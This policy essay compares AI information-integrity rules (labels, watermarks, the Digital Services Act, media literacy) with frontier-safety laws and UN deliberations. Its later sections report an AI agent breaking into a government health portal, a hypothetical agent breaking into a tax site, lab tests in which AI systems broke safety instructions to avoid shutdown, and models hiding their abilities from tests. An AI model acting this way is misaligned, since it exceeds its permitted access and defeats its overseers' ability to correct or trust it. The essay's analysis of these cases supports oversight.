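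In *Why policing truth is no longer enough*, Chesterman (2026) draws on a new global survey and writes that governments are turning their attention to the systems that spread harmful information as fact-checking and AI labels reach their limits. His example is a photograph from August 2026 that seemed to show a crocodile in a Singapore reservoir. The national water agency ran it through several AI detectors, but the results were inconclusive, so the agency suspended water activities and searched for the animal. The photograph turned out to be AI-generated. A reliable record of its origin might have made the search unnecessary. Singapore also charged a man over the image, so the focus on systems has not replaced the policing of false content.

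### Marking AI content in Europe and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, who supply generative AI systems, to mark what their systems produce in a form that software can read. Deployers, who use the systems, must tell people when they publish a deepfake or AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Deployers must label deepfakes and public-interest text, and new generative systems must mark their output |
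| 2 December 2026 | Systems that were on the market before August must mark their output too |
| 2 February 2027 | Providers that signed the code of practice must make their watermark detectors work together |

The first two duties are now law. Providers that don't mark their output risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

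The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with Article 50. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). The company behind Grok, the chatbot that helped with election fakes in the Brennan Center's tests, is not on the published list of signatories. It must still obey Article 50, but has to prove its compliance another way.

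The law has several exceptions. Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's final guidelines also exempt translations and computer code from marking, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). A larger gap is that Article 50 doesn't require social networks to label AI content they only host for other people, because hosting doesn't make them deployers.

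China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, bind platforms. AI services must add a visible label to content that could confuse people and put a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the user declares using AI, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated. If only the platform's own software detects signs of AI, the content is labelled as suspected of being AI-generated.

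This closes the gap that Europe left, and labeling content with three levels of certainty seems more honest than using a single label. But the system also helps the authorities trace content, because the hidden label names the AI service and gives the content a reference number. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the service must then keep records for at least six months. Because China punishes critics, a satirist would have good reason not to ask. There is little independent research on whether China's labels have changed what people believe.

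### How provenance records work, and how people lose or fake them

A provenance record begins with a fingerprint of the file, a short code that software calculates from its contents. Changing even one pixel changes the fingerprint. The camera or image generator adds details such as the time and whether AI was involved, then signs the record with a secret key. A viewer's software recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the fingerprint matches and the signature is valid, nobody has altered the file since it was signed.

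The main standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition of technology and media companies. Its weakness is that the record of origin is attached to the file and isn't part of the picture. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many platforms strip the record from uploads. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with a C2PA record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication of where it came from.

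Even a valid signature shows only who signed a file, so a signed photograph of a staged event is still misleading. A camera can also sign a picture it did not take. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer found a way to make one of its cameras do this.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot or a copy and paste. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a well-known method from 2023, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves, green and red, with a new division at every step. The model picks green tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can repeat the divisions and count the green tokens.

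In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 should be green, and the chance of 130 or more is less than 1 in 50,000. Very short texts are a problem because the same proportion in a 40-token message (26 green) would occur by chance about once in 25 messages, far too often to accuse anyone of using AI. The code of practice requires watermarks only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

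Some critics say that watermarking a model's text by steering its choice of words must make the writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) cites Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, as saying that quality suffers only in very short texts. Anthropic says the watermark in future Claude models will have no practical effect on quality and won't identify the user.

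Rewriting is a more serious problem. If someone replaces half of the 200-token passage with their own words, it will contain about 115 green tokens, and about one in 50 ordinary passages contains that many. The detector can then no longer identify the passage with confidence, although half the text still came from the model.

Watermarks in pictures are sturdier, but each company's detector has traditionally recognised only its own mark, and checking a picture against 50 separate detectors is impractical. A speaker at a European conference session, summarised in Digital Watch's *Information Quality and Integrity* (2026), pointed out that Google's SynthID covered only content from Google's tools. That is changing. In July, Google's Massin (2026) named Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the company's SynthID partners, and the code's February deadline should also help.

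The code usually requires two of these methods because they fail in different ways. Pictures can carry both signed metadata and a watermark, but plain text can carry only a watermark.

Neither method does much to stop a liar who runs a model on their own computer, because they can delete the code that adds the mark. The Commission's guidelines apply Article 50 to complete open-source AI systems but not to components, such as a model by itself. Liars can also forge marks. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich learned to imitate some text watermarks after spending less than $50 on queries. If someone could do the same with video, a corrupt minister could add an AI watermark to a genuine, incriminating recording and claim it was fake.

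### What labels do to belief

People trust content labelled as AI-generated a little less, even when it is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made it seem less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as labelling the headline false. Readers seemed to assume that AI had done all the work, so a newspaper that used AI only to tidy up a true story would lose some trust by saying so.

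Labels do less to stop persuasion. In another experiment, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments for various policies. The arguments changed their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and telling people that AI wrote them made no detectable difference, although nearly everyone believed the label. Disregarding the label is reasonable if the argument is good, but harder to defend if the evidence is fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found that deepfaked confessions still influenced judgements of guilt among people who had accepted a warning that the video was fake.

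Labels may also affect how people judge unlabeled content. When Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines, people considered the remaining false headlines more accurate, perhaps because they assumed someone had checked them. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. The study tested fact-checkers' warnings, but AI labels could easily have the same effect.

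Suppose a feed has 1,000 pictures, of which AI made 300, and 50 of those are meant to deceive. If honest users label all 250 of their AI pictures and deceivers label none, 750 pictures have no label. The chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-made falls from 30% to 6.7%, so viewers are right to be less suspicious that AI made it. But the chance that it is a deceptive fake rises from 5% to 6.7%, so a viewer who takes "no label" to mean "trustworthy" is worse off than before.

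At the session that Digital Watch summarised, the communication researcher Pascal Schneiders said there is still little evidence on whether labels help people distinguish deceptive AI content from other deceptive content. He added that people forget which posts had labels and may tire of seeing them. He would rather make verified material from trusted sources easy to find, which fits Pennycook's result. PPC Land quotes Meta's warning that too many labels could end up "overwhelming people". Meta has a commercial interest in fewer rules, but its warning is consistent with this research.

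Even a label that everyone notices may not limit the harm. A participant from the Council of Europe described AI-generated anti-immigration images that were clearly marked as synthetic but reached millions of people because platforms promoted them.

### What the Digital Services Act asks of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with that kind of promotion. Its strictest rules, which have applied since 2023, cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once a year, each company must assess how its service could contribute to certain harms, including damage to elections and public debate. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce them, such as changing its recommendation system, and pay for an independent audit. The Act also suggests marking deepfakes, which partly makes up for the gap in Article 50. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

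Before an election, for instance, a platform might find that new accounts can get a video into millions of feeds overnight. Under the Act, it could limit how fast posts from new accounts spread, whatever their politics, and wouldn't have to delete the false videos. An auditor would check whether it had imposed the limit. But companies write their own assessments and have little reason to look hard for problems that would be expensive to fix.

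In December 2025 the European Commission imposed the first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million on X. It objected that X sold blue ticks to anyone, which misled users about whose identity it had verified. It also objected that X kept a poor advertising archive and obstructed researchers. None of these objections required officials to decide whether a post was true. The Commission has found it harder to deal with the spread of disinformation itself, where it has to show that a company's precautions were inadequate.

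Enforcement also depends on national authorities and courts. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that in October Ireland's High Court rejected X's challenge to how the media regulator handles users' complaints. In Germany, the campaign group Alliance4Europe won an out-of-court dispute with Meta over content from the Russian broadcaster RT, but then had to sue for its costs, which few ordinary users would do.

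### Can researchers see what platforms do?

Since October 2025, researchers have been able to ask for data that platforms don't publish. They apply to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform has its European headquarters, and show that they are independent, can keep the data safe and are studying a risk that the Act covers. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets.

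Progress on access to platform data has been slow. EU DisinfoLab reports that slow regulators and resistance from platforms stalled requests from AlgorithmWatch, a German research and campaign group. In *The world has a new answer to disinformation* (2026), NORDIS, a Nordic network that studies digital media, identifies access to data as a major blind spot in information-integrity policy. It also asks who can verify the data that platforms supply, and which organisations can afford to analyse it.

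Chesterman points out that privacy law limits the personal data available for targeting people but can also hide manipulation from researchers. He suggests a UN model agreement that would define which data approved researchers may see, with an independent body to rule on refusals. His benchmark is three pilot schemes within five years, covering elections, health and climate. He thinks governments that cannot see what is happening resort to crude measures such as vague "fake news" laws and internet shutdowns. If he is right, better access to data would also protect free expression.

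The lack of data makes it hard to say whether the Act has reduced falsehoods. In 2025, a group led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback estimated that misinformation made up about a fifth of what people saw when they searched for contested subjects on TikTok, compared with about 2% on LinkedIn. Repeating the measurement would show whether those figures were falling, but it couldn't prove that the Act was responsible.

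Experiments that changed people's social media feeds have had mixed results. Before the American election of 2020, researchers working with Meta replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed for thousands of users. After three months they found no significant change in political polarisation, and users had seen more content from untrustworthy sources. A later team used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down people's feeds on X without the company's cooperation, which few studies of platforms can do. Within ten days, users felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. So ranking can affect how people feel about the other party, but an obvious remedy may fail, and regulators should want a remedy tested before they require it.

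People who fight disinformation for a living mostly think platforms are the right target. *Disinformation in practice* (Altay, 2026) surveyed 106 French practitioners from the military, government, media and other organisations. They blamed platforms and amplification more than public demand for disinformation. These practitioners know the problem well, but their opinions can't show how much false information would still spread if platforms changed.

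### Making technology companies pay for news

Canada's Online News Act, fully in force since December 2023, shows how payment laws can go wrong. It requires the largest platforms to negotiate payments with news outlets, with an arbitrator if talks fail. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. Each outlet's share depends largely on how many journalists it employs, which rewards hiring reporters rather than attracting clicks. Meta instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. A year later, researchers at the Media Ecosystem Observatory found that Canadian outlets had lost about 85% of their engagement on the two platforms, and that roughly 30% of local outlets had stopped posting on social media.

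AI companies might find it harder to go without news, because a chatbot needs it to answer questions about recent events. But a single newspaper has little bargaining power, because if one of 20 papers that covered a national story blocks the chatbot, the company can use the other 19. The papers can then undercut one another, which is a good argument for letting them negotiate together.

Copyright law could give outlets more power, but how it applies to AI is unsettled. Under a 2019 EU directive, companies may copy material for automated analysis if they have lawful access to it and the owner has not opted out. Publishers and AI companies disagree about how far this covers training generative models. Şimşek wants lawmakers to treat training separately from retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up an article to answer a question. A newspaper might accept a single payment for training, but retrieval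 competes directly with visits to its site. Şimşek also asks whether reporters should get a share of the money, since owners could otherwise keep it and continue cutting staff.

Other options include a levy on AI companies, public subsidies and a duty to link to sources. A company can't avoid a levy by dropping news, provided the amount doesn't depend on how much news it uses. But somebody has to distribute the money, and a government could favour friendly outlets.

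Legislatures can also take back public money, as the US Congress did in July 2025 with about $1.1 billion it had set aside for public broadcasting. Zuckerman (2026) judges in *Civic Information Architecture* that the loss leaves some of America's poorest communities knowing even less about local politics. An independent fund that receives several years' money in advance would be safer from a hostile legislature, though not completely safe.

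Fairly good evidence supports paying for local reporting. One American study found that after a local newspaper closed, the area's public borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, probably because lenders expected less scrutiny of officials. On $100 million of debt, that is $50,000 to $110,000 a year, about the cost of employing a reporter.

Getting people to read the reporting is harder. In a Pennsylvania experiment, researchers offered about 2,500 people a free subscription to a regional newspaper, and fewer than 2% accepted. A reporter may still keep officials honest even if only the officials read the story, but subsidies alone won't give a divided town a common source of facts.

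### Teaching people to judge what they read

Many governments also want schools to teach media literacy, the skills of finding information and judging its sources. A 2023 California law requires the state's curriculum advisers to consider adding it to English, science, mathematics and history when they next revise the guidelines for each subject. Schools would not need a separate course, but revisions are years apart, and the law does not require any test of whether pupils learn these skills.

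Brief lessons can help people spot false news, though not everywhere. After reading Facebook's tips, Americans were about a quarter better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones. The tips also helped a well-educated sample in India but had no detectable effect in a rural one. In the Indian state of Bihar, an hour-long lesson at home made no difference on average. A later programme there, which gave more than 13,000 teenagers four classroom sessions over several months, worked much better. The pupils were still better at recognising false claims four months afterwards, and some of what they learned reached their parents.

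"Inoculation" is a quicker approach that shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique before they encounter it in earnest. In one campaign, researchers bought YouTube advertisements explaining emotionally manipulative language and the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. Within a day, viewers were about 5 percentage points better at identifying these techniques. That is impressive for a 90-second video, but recognising a technique in a quiz is easier than resisting it when it supports your own side.

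Some lessons in spotting false stories also make people doubt true ones. If a reader sees 90 true stories and 10 false ones, a lesson that cuts her belief in the false ones from 40% to 30% and in the true ones from 80% to 76% leads her to believe one fewer false story but three or four fewer true ones. A study in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong found that several common interventions, including media-literacy tips and fact-checks, had this kind of side effect. Teachers should spend as much time on how to recognise a good source as on how to spot a bad one, and researchers should test both skills.

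NORDIS accepts that media literacy is essential but warns that relying on it too heavily makes individuals responsible for problems they can't solve. A careful reader can check where a photograph came from, but she can't see why an algorithm showed it to her or bring back a newspaper that has closed. The criticism is strongest for people with little time. If someone sees 60 stories a day and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take five hours.

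EU DisinfoLab reports that Poland and Britain have set up national centres to prepare for hostile information campaigns, and that Austria is planning one. Such a centre could detect a foreign operation early and warn everyone at once, which no individual reader can do. But the head of the Polish centre has named Grzegorz Braun, a far-right politician, as a threat to state security. That judgement may be fair, but a government agency that judges the government's opponents needs strict limits. Critics have accused the British centre of censorship, and even some sympathetic observers want the government to spell out what it will and won't do.

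### Is information integrity too broad to guide action?

NORDIS doubts that a concept covering journalism, AI, elections, education and public trust can guide anyone unless each country adapts it to its own circumstances. Even the Nordic countries differ from one another, though international frameworks often assume that democracies work in similar ways. A country with trusted public broadcasters and weak platform oversight needs different laws from one where most towns have no reporter.

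Timcke (2025) makes almost the opposite complaint in *Fighting Disinformation Demands Confronting Social and Economic Drivers*. He argues that the policies are too narrow because they concentrate on platforms and ignore the economic conditions and political choices that make people receptive to disinformation, and he calls this a kind of security theatre. People in a factory town that has lost its jobs may well distrust official statements for reasons that content labels won't address. But including employment and housing in information policy would make the concept of information integrity even broader and NORDIS's objection even harder to answer.

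Both complaints are reasonable, since the concept is very broad and most of the laws are narrow. Chesterman blames a lack of mechanisms rather than a lack of principles. For example, the UN's principles call for researchers to have access to data but don't specify who may see which data or under what safeguards. More specific goals would help. A government that promises to improve information integrity can always claim some progress. If it promises that every town of 10,000 people will have a reporter at council meetings within three years, anyone can check whether it kept that promise.

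## How do information-integrity and frontier-safety proposals compare?

Frontier-safety rules mostly bind the few companies that train the largest AI models, while information rules bind the platforms, AI services and people that publish or promote content. Each therefore misses most of the harm the other is meant to prevent. Almost no frontier-safety rules apply to someone who makes a deepfake on a laptop, for example, and if a company's AI agent broke into a government computer, almost no information rules would cover it. Both cover manipulation by chatbots, and they could share outside testing and incident reports.

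### What the frontier-safety proposals ask for

The EU has the most demanding frontier-safety law in force. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations or if the European Commission designates it. The developer must test the model (including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour), reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

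The Act does cover information harms, since its preamble lists disinformation and damage to democratic processes among the possible systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which requires signatories to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to fewer models, only those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. They have 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees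 who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Information harms don't count as catastrophic risks under SB 53. A catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does protect a small set of facts by barring developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

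The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. None of these steps concerns false information, which is consistent with the administration's instruction to its own standards agency to drop the subject.

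Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Few information harms would meet that test, because they tend to build up gradually. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. If the new wording is broad, it might displace state laws on political deepfakes as well as SB 53.

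The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the least demanding of these proposals. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither promise is specific to information integrity, although signatories could choose to treat a large influence campaign as a serious incident.

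### The two families side by side

| | Information-integrity rules | Frontier-safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Harm targeted | Deception, hidden use of AI, harmful amplification, loss of reporting | Mass casualties, major cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Party regulated | Platforms, AI services, people who publish deepfakes | Developers of the largest models |
| Trigger | Type of content, or number of users | Computing power used in training, sometimes revenue |
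| Duty | Label content, assess and reduce risks, share data | Test models, secure them, report incidents |
| Proof of compliance | Working labels and watermarks, audits, data for researchers | Published frameworks, test results, outside evaluations |
| Enforcer | European Commission, national regulators, courts | European Commission, California's attorney general; nobody for voluntary pledges |
| Main gap | People who run models privately and ignore the rules | Small models, and harm short of catastrophe |

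A regulator can count a platform's users or a model's training calculations without judging anyone's opinions, so rules triggered by these numbers are hard to abuse. But neither number measures harm directly. A platform with 40 million European users is exempt from the strictest EU rules even if it is full of fabricated news, and a model just below the training threshold may be as dangerous as one just above it.

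### Two cases

In the first case, a man uses a small open model on his own computer to make a video of a candidate taking a bribe. He posts it on a large social network five days before an election.

In the second case, an AI company's agent can't get the figures it needs for a research task from a tax authority's website. It breaks in, much as an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, and copies private files, but nobody is hurt.

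| Rule | Deepfake of a candidate | Break-in by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for systemic-risk models | Miss it: the model is too small | Reach it, if the Act covers the model |
| SB 53 | Misses it: the model is too small | Probably misses it: nobody is hurt |
| White House Accord | Misses it | Partly: auditors might notice poor monitoring |
| Power to block models in Anthropic's draft | Misses it | Misses it, unless catastrophe is imminent |
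| Paris Call | Probably misses it | Partly: signatories could share an alert |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | Partly: some users must label deepfakes | Misses it |
| EU's Digital Services Act | Reaches the platform | Misses it |
| US state laws on political deepfakes | Reach the man, if anyone can identify him | Miss it |

A little arithmetic shows how far the small model is from the thresholds. A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) times the number of tokens it learns from. For 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

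6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³.

That is about a fourteenth of the European threshold and less than a hundredth of California's. The calculation for a video generator would be different, but small ones also fall well below both thresholds.

A threshold based on computing power makes sense for dangers that only the largest models pose. Persuasion doesn't seem to be one of them, since small models can match large ones after the right training. Lowering the threshold enough to cover these small models would also cover universities and small companies, and it still wouldn't stop anyone who already has a copy of a model from misusing it. The United Nations scientific panel warns that once developers have released a model's weights (its parameters), they can do almost nothing to prevent such misuse.

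Article 50 does slightly better, but the AI Act doesn't count people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A campaign consultant would therefore have to label the video, while a private citizen acting for personal reasons arguably would not. American state laws often cover private citizens, but they are vulnerable to legal challenges. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms and the other because it violated free speech.

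That leaves the platform as the most practical place to act. It can slow the video's spread or label it as fake, whoever made it and whatever model they used. But five days is a short time, and the Digital Services Act doesn't guarantee that a platform's precautions will work on a particular video.

The break-in is a frontier-safety issue, but SB 53 would probably not require the company to report it. A "critical safety incident" must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that gets past a tax authority's controls without deceiving the company that runs it meets none of these conditions. California could close this gap by adding serious unauthorised intrusions to the definition.

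The European code is stricter because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn of it. That would have made a difference in the Medicare case, where OpenAI did not tell Australia until the month after it learned of the break-in. But developers report to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, which would still have to warn the system's owner. The Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so it might not cover a model used only internally.

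Ordinary hacking laws may not help much either, because they usually punish people who meant to gain access without permission, and nobody at the company meant to.

### Manipulation is on both agendas

The EU's code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It focuses on effects on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions, especially through long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The eight-week experiment with hidden arguments about basic income tested almost exactly this danger. The code requires developers to assess the danger before releasing a frontier model and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

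OpenAI has moved the other way. Its original *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous behaviour. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness in text as borderline "medium", the model's highest score. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a risk is tracked only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion by other means, such as rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

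Google DeepMind added manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The framework's third version sets a warning level for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said this put into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people.

The two companies could agree on every experiment and still disagree about which harms belong on the list. OpenAI's conditions exclude gradual harm almost by definition, so a slow loss of trust would never qualify, however large it became. They would also exclude most of the small disruptions that Kasirzadeh fears could add up to a catastrophe.

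The evidence partly supports each company's choice. Hidden persuasion had almost no effect over eight weeks, which makes OpenAI's decision look reasonable. But open conversations changed people's opinions and led some to sign petitions, and a model's persuasiveness can change quickly. The UN panel cites research in which further training raised it by up to 51%, and different instructions raised it by up to 27%. A reassuring test of one version may therefore be a poor guide to the next. On balance, Google's choice seems better, because testing before release is a small burden compared with finding out afterwards that hundreds of millions of people have been talking to a much more persuasive chatbot.

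OpenAI's choice matters less in Europe than it seems to, because the company signed the EU's code and still has to assess harmful manipulation there. Google signed too. Meta refused, and xAI, the company behind Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers manipulation. California has no such requirement. SB 53 makes large developers explain any material change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, but those frameworks have to cover only catastrophic risks.

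### Shared reality and loss of control in the UN panel's report

The UN's scientific panel has to deal with both agendas. Of its co-chairs, Maria Ressa is closely associated with information integrity and Yoshua Bengio with frontier safety. Bengio described the panel's working methods to the General Assembly in June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members ranked their preferences among seven working groups. Security and information went to separate groups, but everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings so that the groups did not work in isolation.

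In the July report, a chapter on AI agents comes directly before one on shared reality. In the first, the panel warns that the risk of losing control of AI systems grows as people give them more freedom to act, and that safety tests are unreliable if a model can hide its abilities or intentions. In the second, the panel describes "epistemic erosion", a gradual weakening of people's collective ability to tell truth from falsehood, along with the liar's dividend and synthetic consensus.

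The report's summary separates information integrity from frontier safety mainly by time. The panel lists the erosion of information integrity among the harms AI is already causing, and discusses control when it considers possible future "catastrophic outcomes". The two categories overlap, though, because the panel also includes disinformation among the malicious uses that could contribute to a catastrophe, and notes that some agents already violate their instructions.

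Some dangers fall under both information integrity and frontier safety, so someone who studied only elections or only AI control would see only part of them. The panel treats sycophancy as a threat to shared reality in one chapter and as a failure of alignment (making AI behave as people intend) in another. It also lists influence operations among the risks of AI agents.

The evidence is uneven on both sides. The panel cites a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. That is about two per country, which shows how widely the practice had spread but does not measure its effect. The panel's account of deepfakes also covers Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election. But its evidence there concerns a platform that reportedly showed test accounts several times more content supporting one candidate than a rival. The platform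 disputes this, and lawyers are still arguing over the annulment. If the findings are right, labels on deepfakes would not have solved the problem.

The panel's evidence on control comes partly from laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also says it can't yet draw confident conclusions about some subjects, including the use of AI by private groups to make chemical or biological weapons. Its report therefore doesn't support the claim that one side has proof and the other has only fears.

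Ressa told the General Assembly that agreement among 40 experts pulls a report towards the centre, so governments should read it as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She is probably right about the most disputed findings. But a consensus report can also contain a weak claim that nobody cared enough to challenge. The statement that deepfakes heavily influenced some elections looks like one. The panel cautions that its members do not necessarily endorse every point.

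The report also doesn't rank the two dangers. The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The report's chapter on information calls a shift from moderating content to regulating the design of systems the "most urgent" change in governance, but in context this is a comparison among ways to protect information and doesn't place information above control.

The co-chairs' statements are closer than their reputations suggest. When the United Nations (2026) released the report, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. By September they sounded further apart. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of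 control as three major threats at a high-level Security Council meeting. He may have left out the loss of shared reality because the Council deals with international security, and he could have counted influence operations as misuse.

### What governments did with the report in Geneva

The panel presented its report on 6 July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting open to every country. Delegations from 163 countries attended the two-day event in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

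Secretary-General António Guterres came close to the information-first view in his opening speech, which UN Transcripts' *Setting the Scene* records. He drew three warnings from the panel's work, about speed, power and truth. On truth, he said that a society "that cannot agree on what is real cannot defend itself".

He then set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Under safety, he asked for common baselines and tests for frontier systems, which addresses the warning about speed. Under capacity, he proposed a global fund for skills, data and computing power, which addresses the warning about power. None of the four addresses the warning about truth, not even transparency, which was about the electricity, water and land that data centres use.

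Information integrity had a side event on the second day of the UN Global AI Dialogue, which an attendee described in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 1*. Some campaigners wanted the official outcome to include both information integrity and frontier safety. A civil-society report, summarised in CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, called for a single list of prohibitions covering both manipulative AI design and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats.

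The two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue published a summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw agreement emerging, and neither information integrity nor loss of control is among them. The points of emerging agreement were that AI could help development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity; that countries are unequally equipped to develop and govern it; that human rights matter throughout, particularly the protection of children; and that no government or company can govern AI alone.

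So both agendas lost out to a third, access to AI. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, reached a similar conclusion from the countries' written statements. The statements' recurring theme was universal access to the technology and the ability to govern it. They contained very little on where countries might discuss AI as a threat to peace or security. Countries also split over human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded AI policy in human rights law, while the statement from the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom.

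That split makes a strong agreement on information integrity hard to imagine, since governments that won't mention freedom are unlikely to accept limits on their own power over news. The problem for frontier safety is that most delegations had no frontier developer to regulate, since American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models the UN panel counts from 2025. Access to AI, by contrast, offers nearly every government something it wants. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, a research group at New York University, argues that the basic difficulty of such a forum is that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator.

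Countries will have to discuss priorities more directly in 2027. According to the center's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, and its results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact that September.

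*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, published by the same center in January 2026, covers both agendas. The first two of its six suggested outcomes are a global framework for evaluating frontier models and a declaration on AI and information integrity. The plan is more practical on frontier safety because it would have models tested, while for information integrity it proposes only a declaration. Countries could make the declaration as practical as the framework by agreeing, for example, on the data that platforms must give researchers.

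### Where the agendas compete, and what they could share

The two agendas compete most directly for people who can test AI models. The UN panel finds that even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up. Outside evaluators may also soon be scarce. The White House Accord requires six companies to hire auditors by the end of December, and the EU's code generally calls for signatories to use independent evaluators. Any new duty to test what chatbots tell voters would increase demand for them. Diplomatic time is also limited, since the Dialogue lasts only two days a year.

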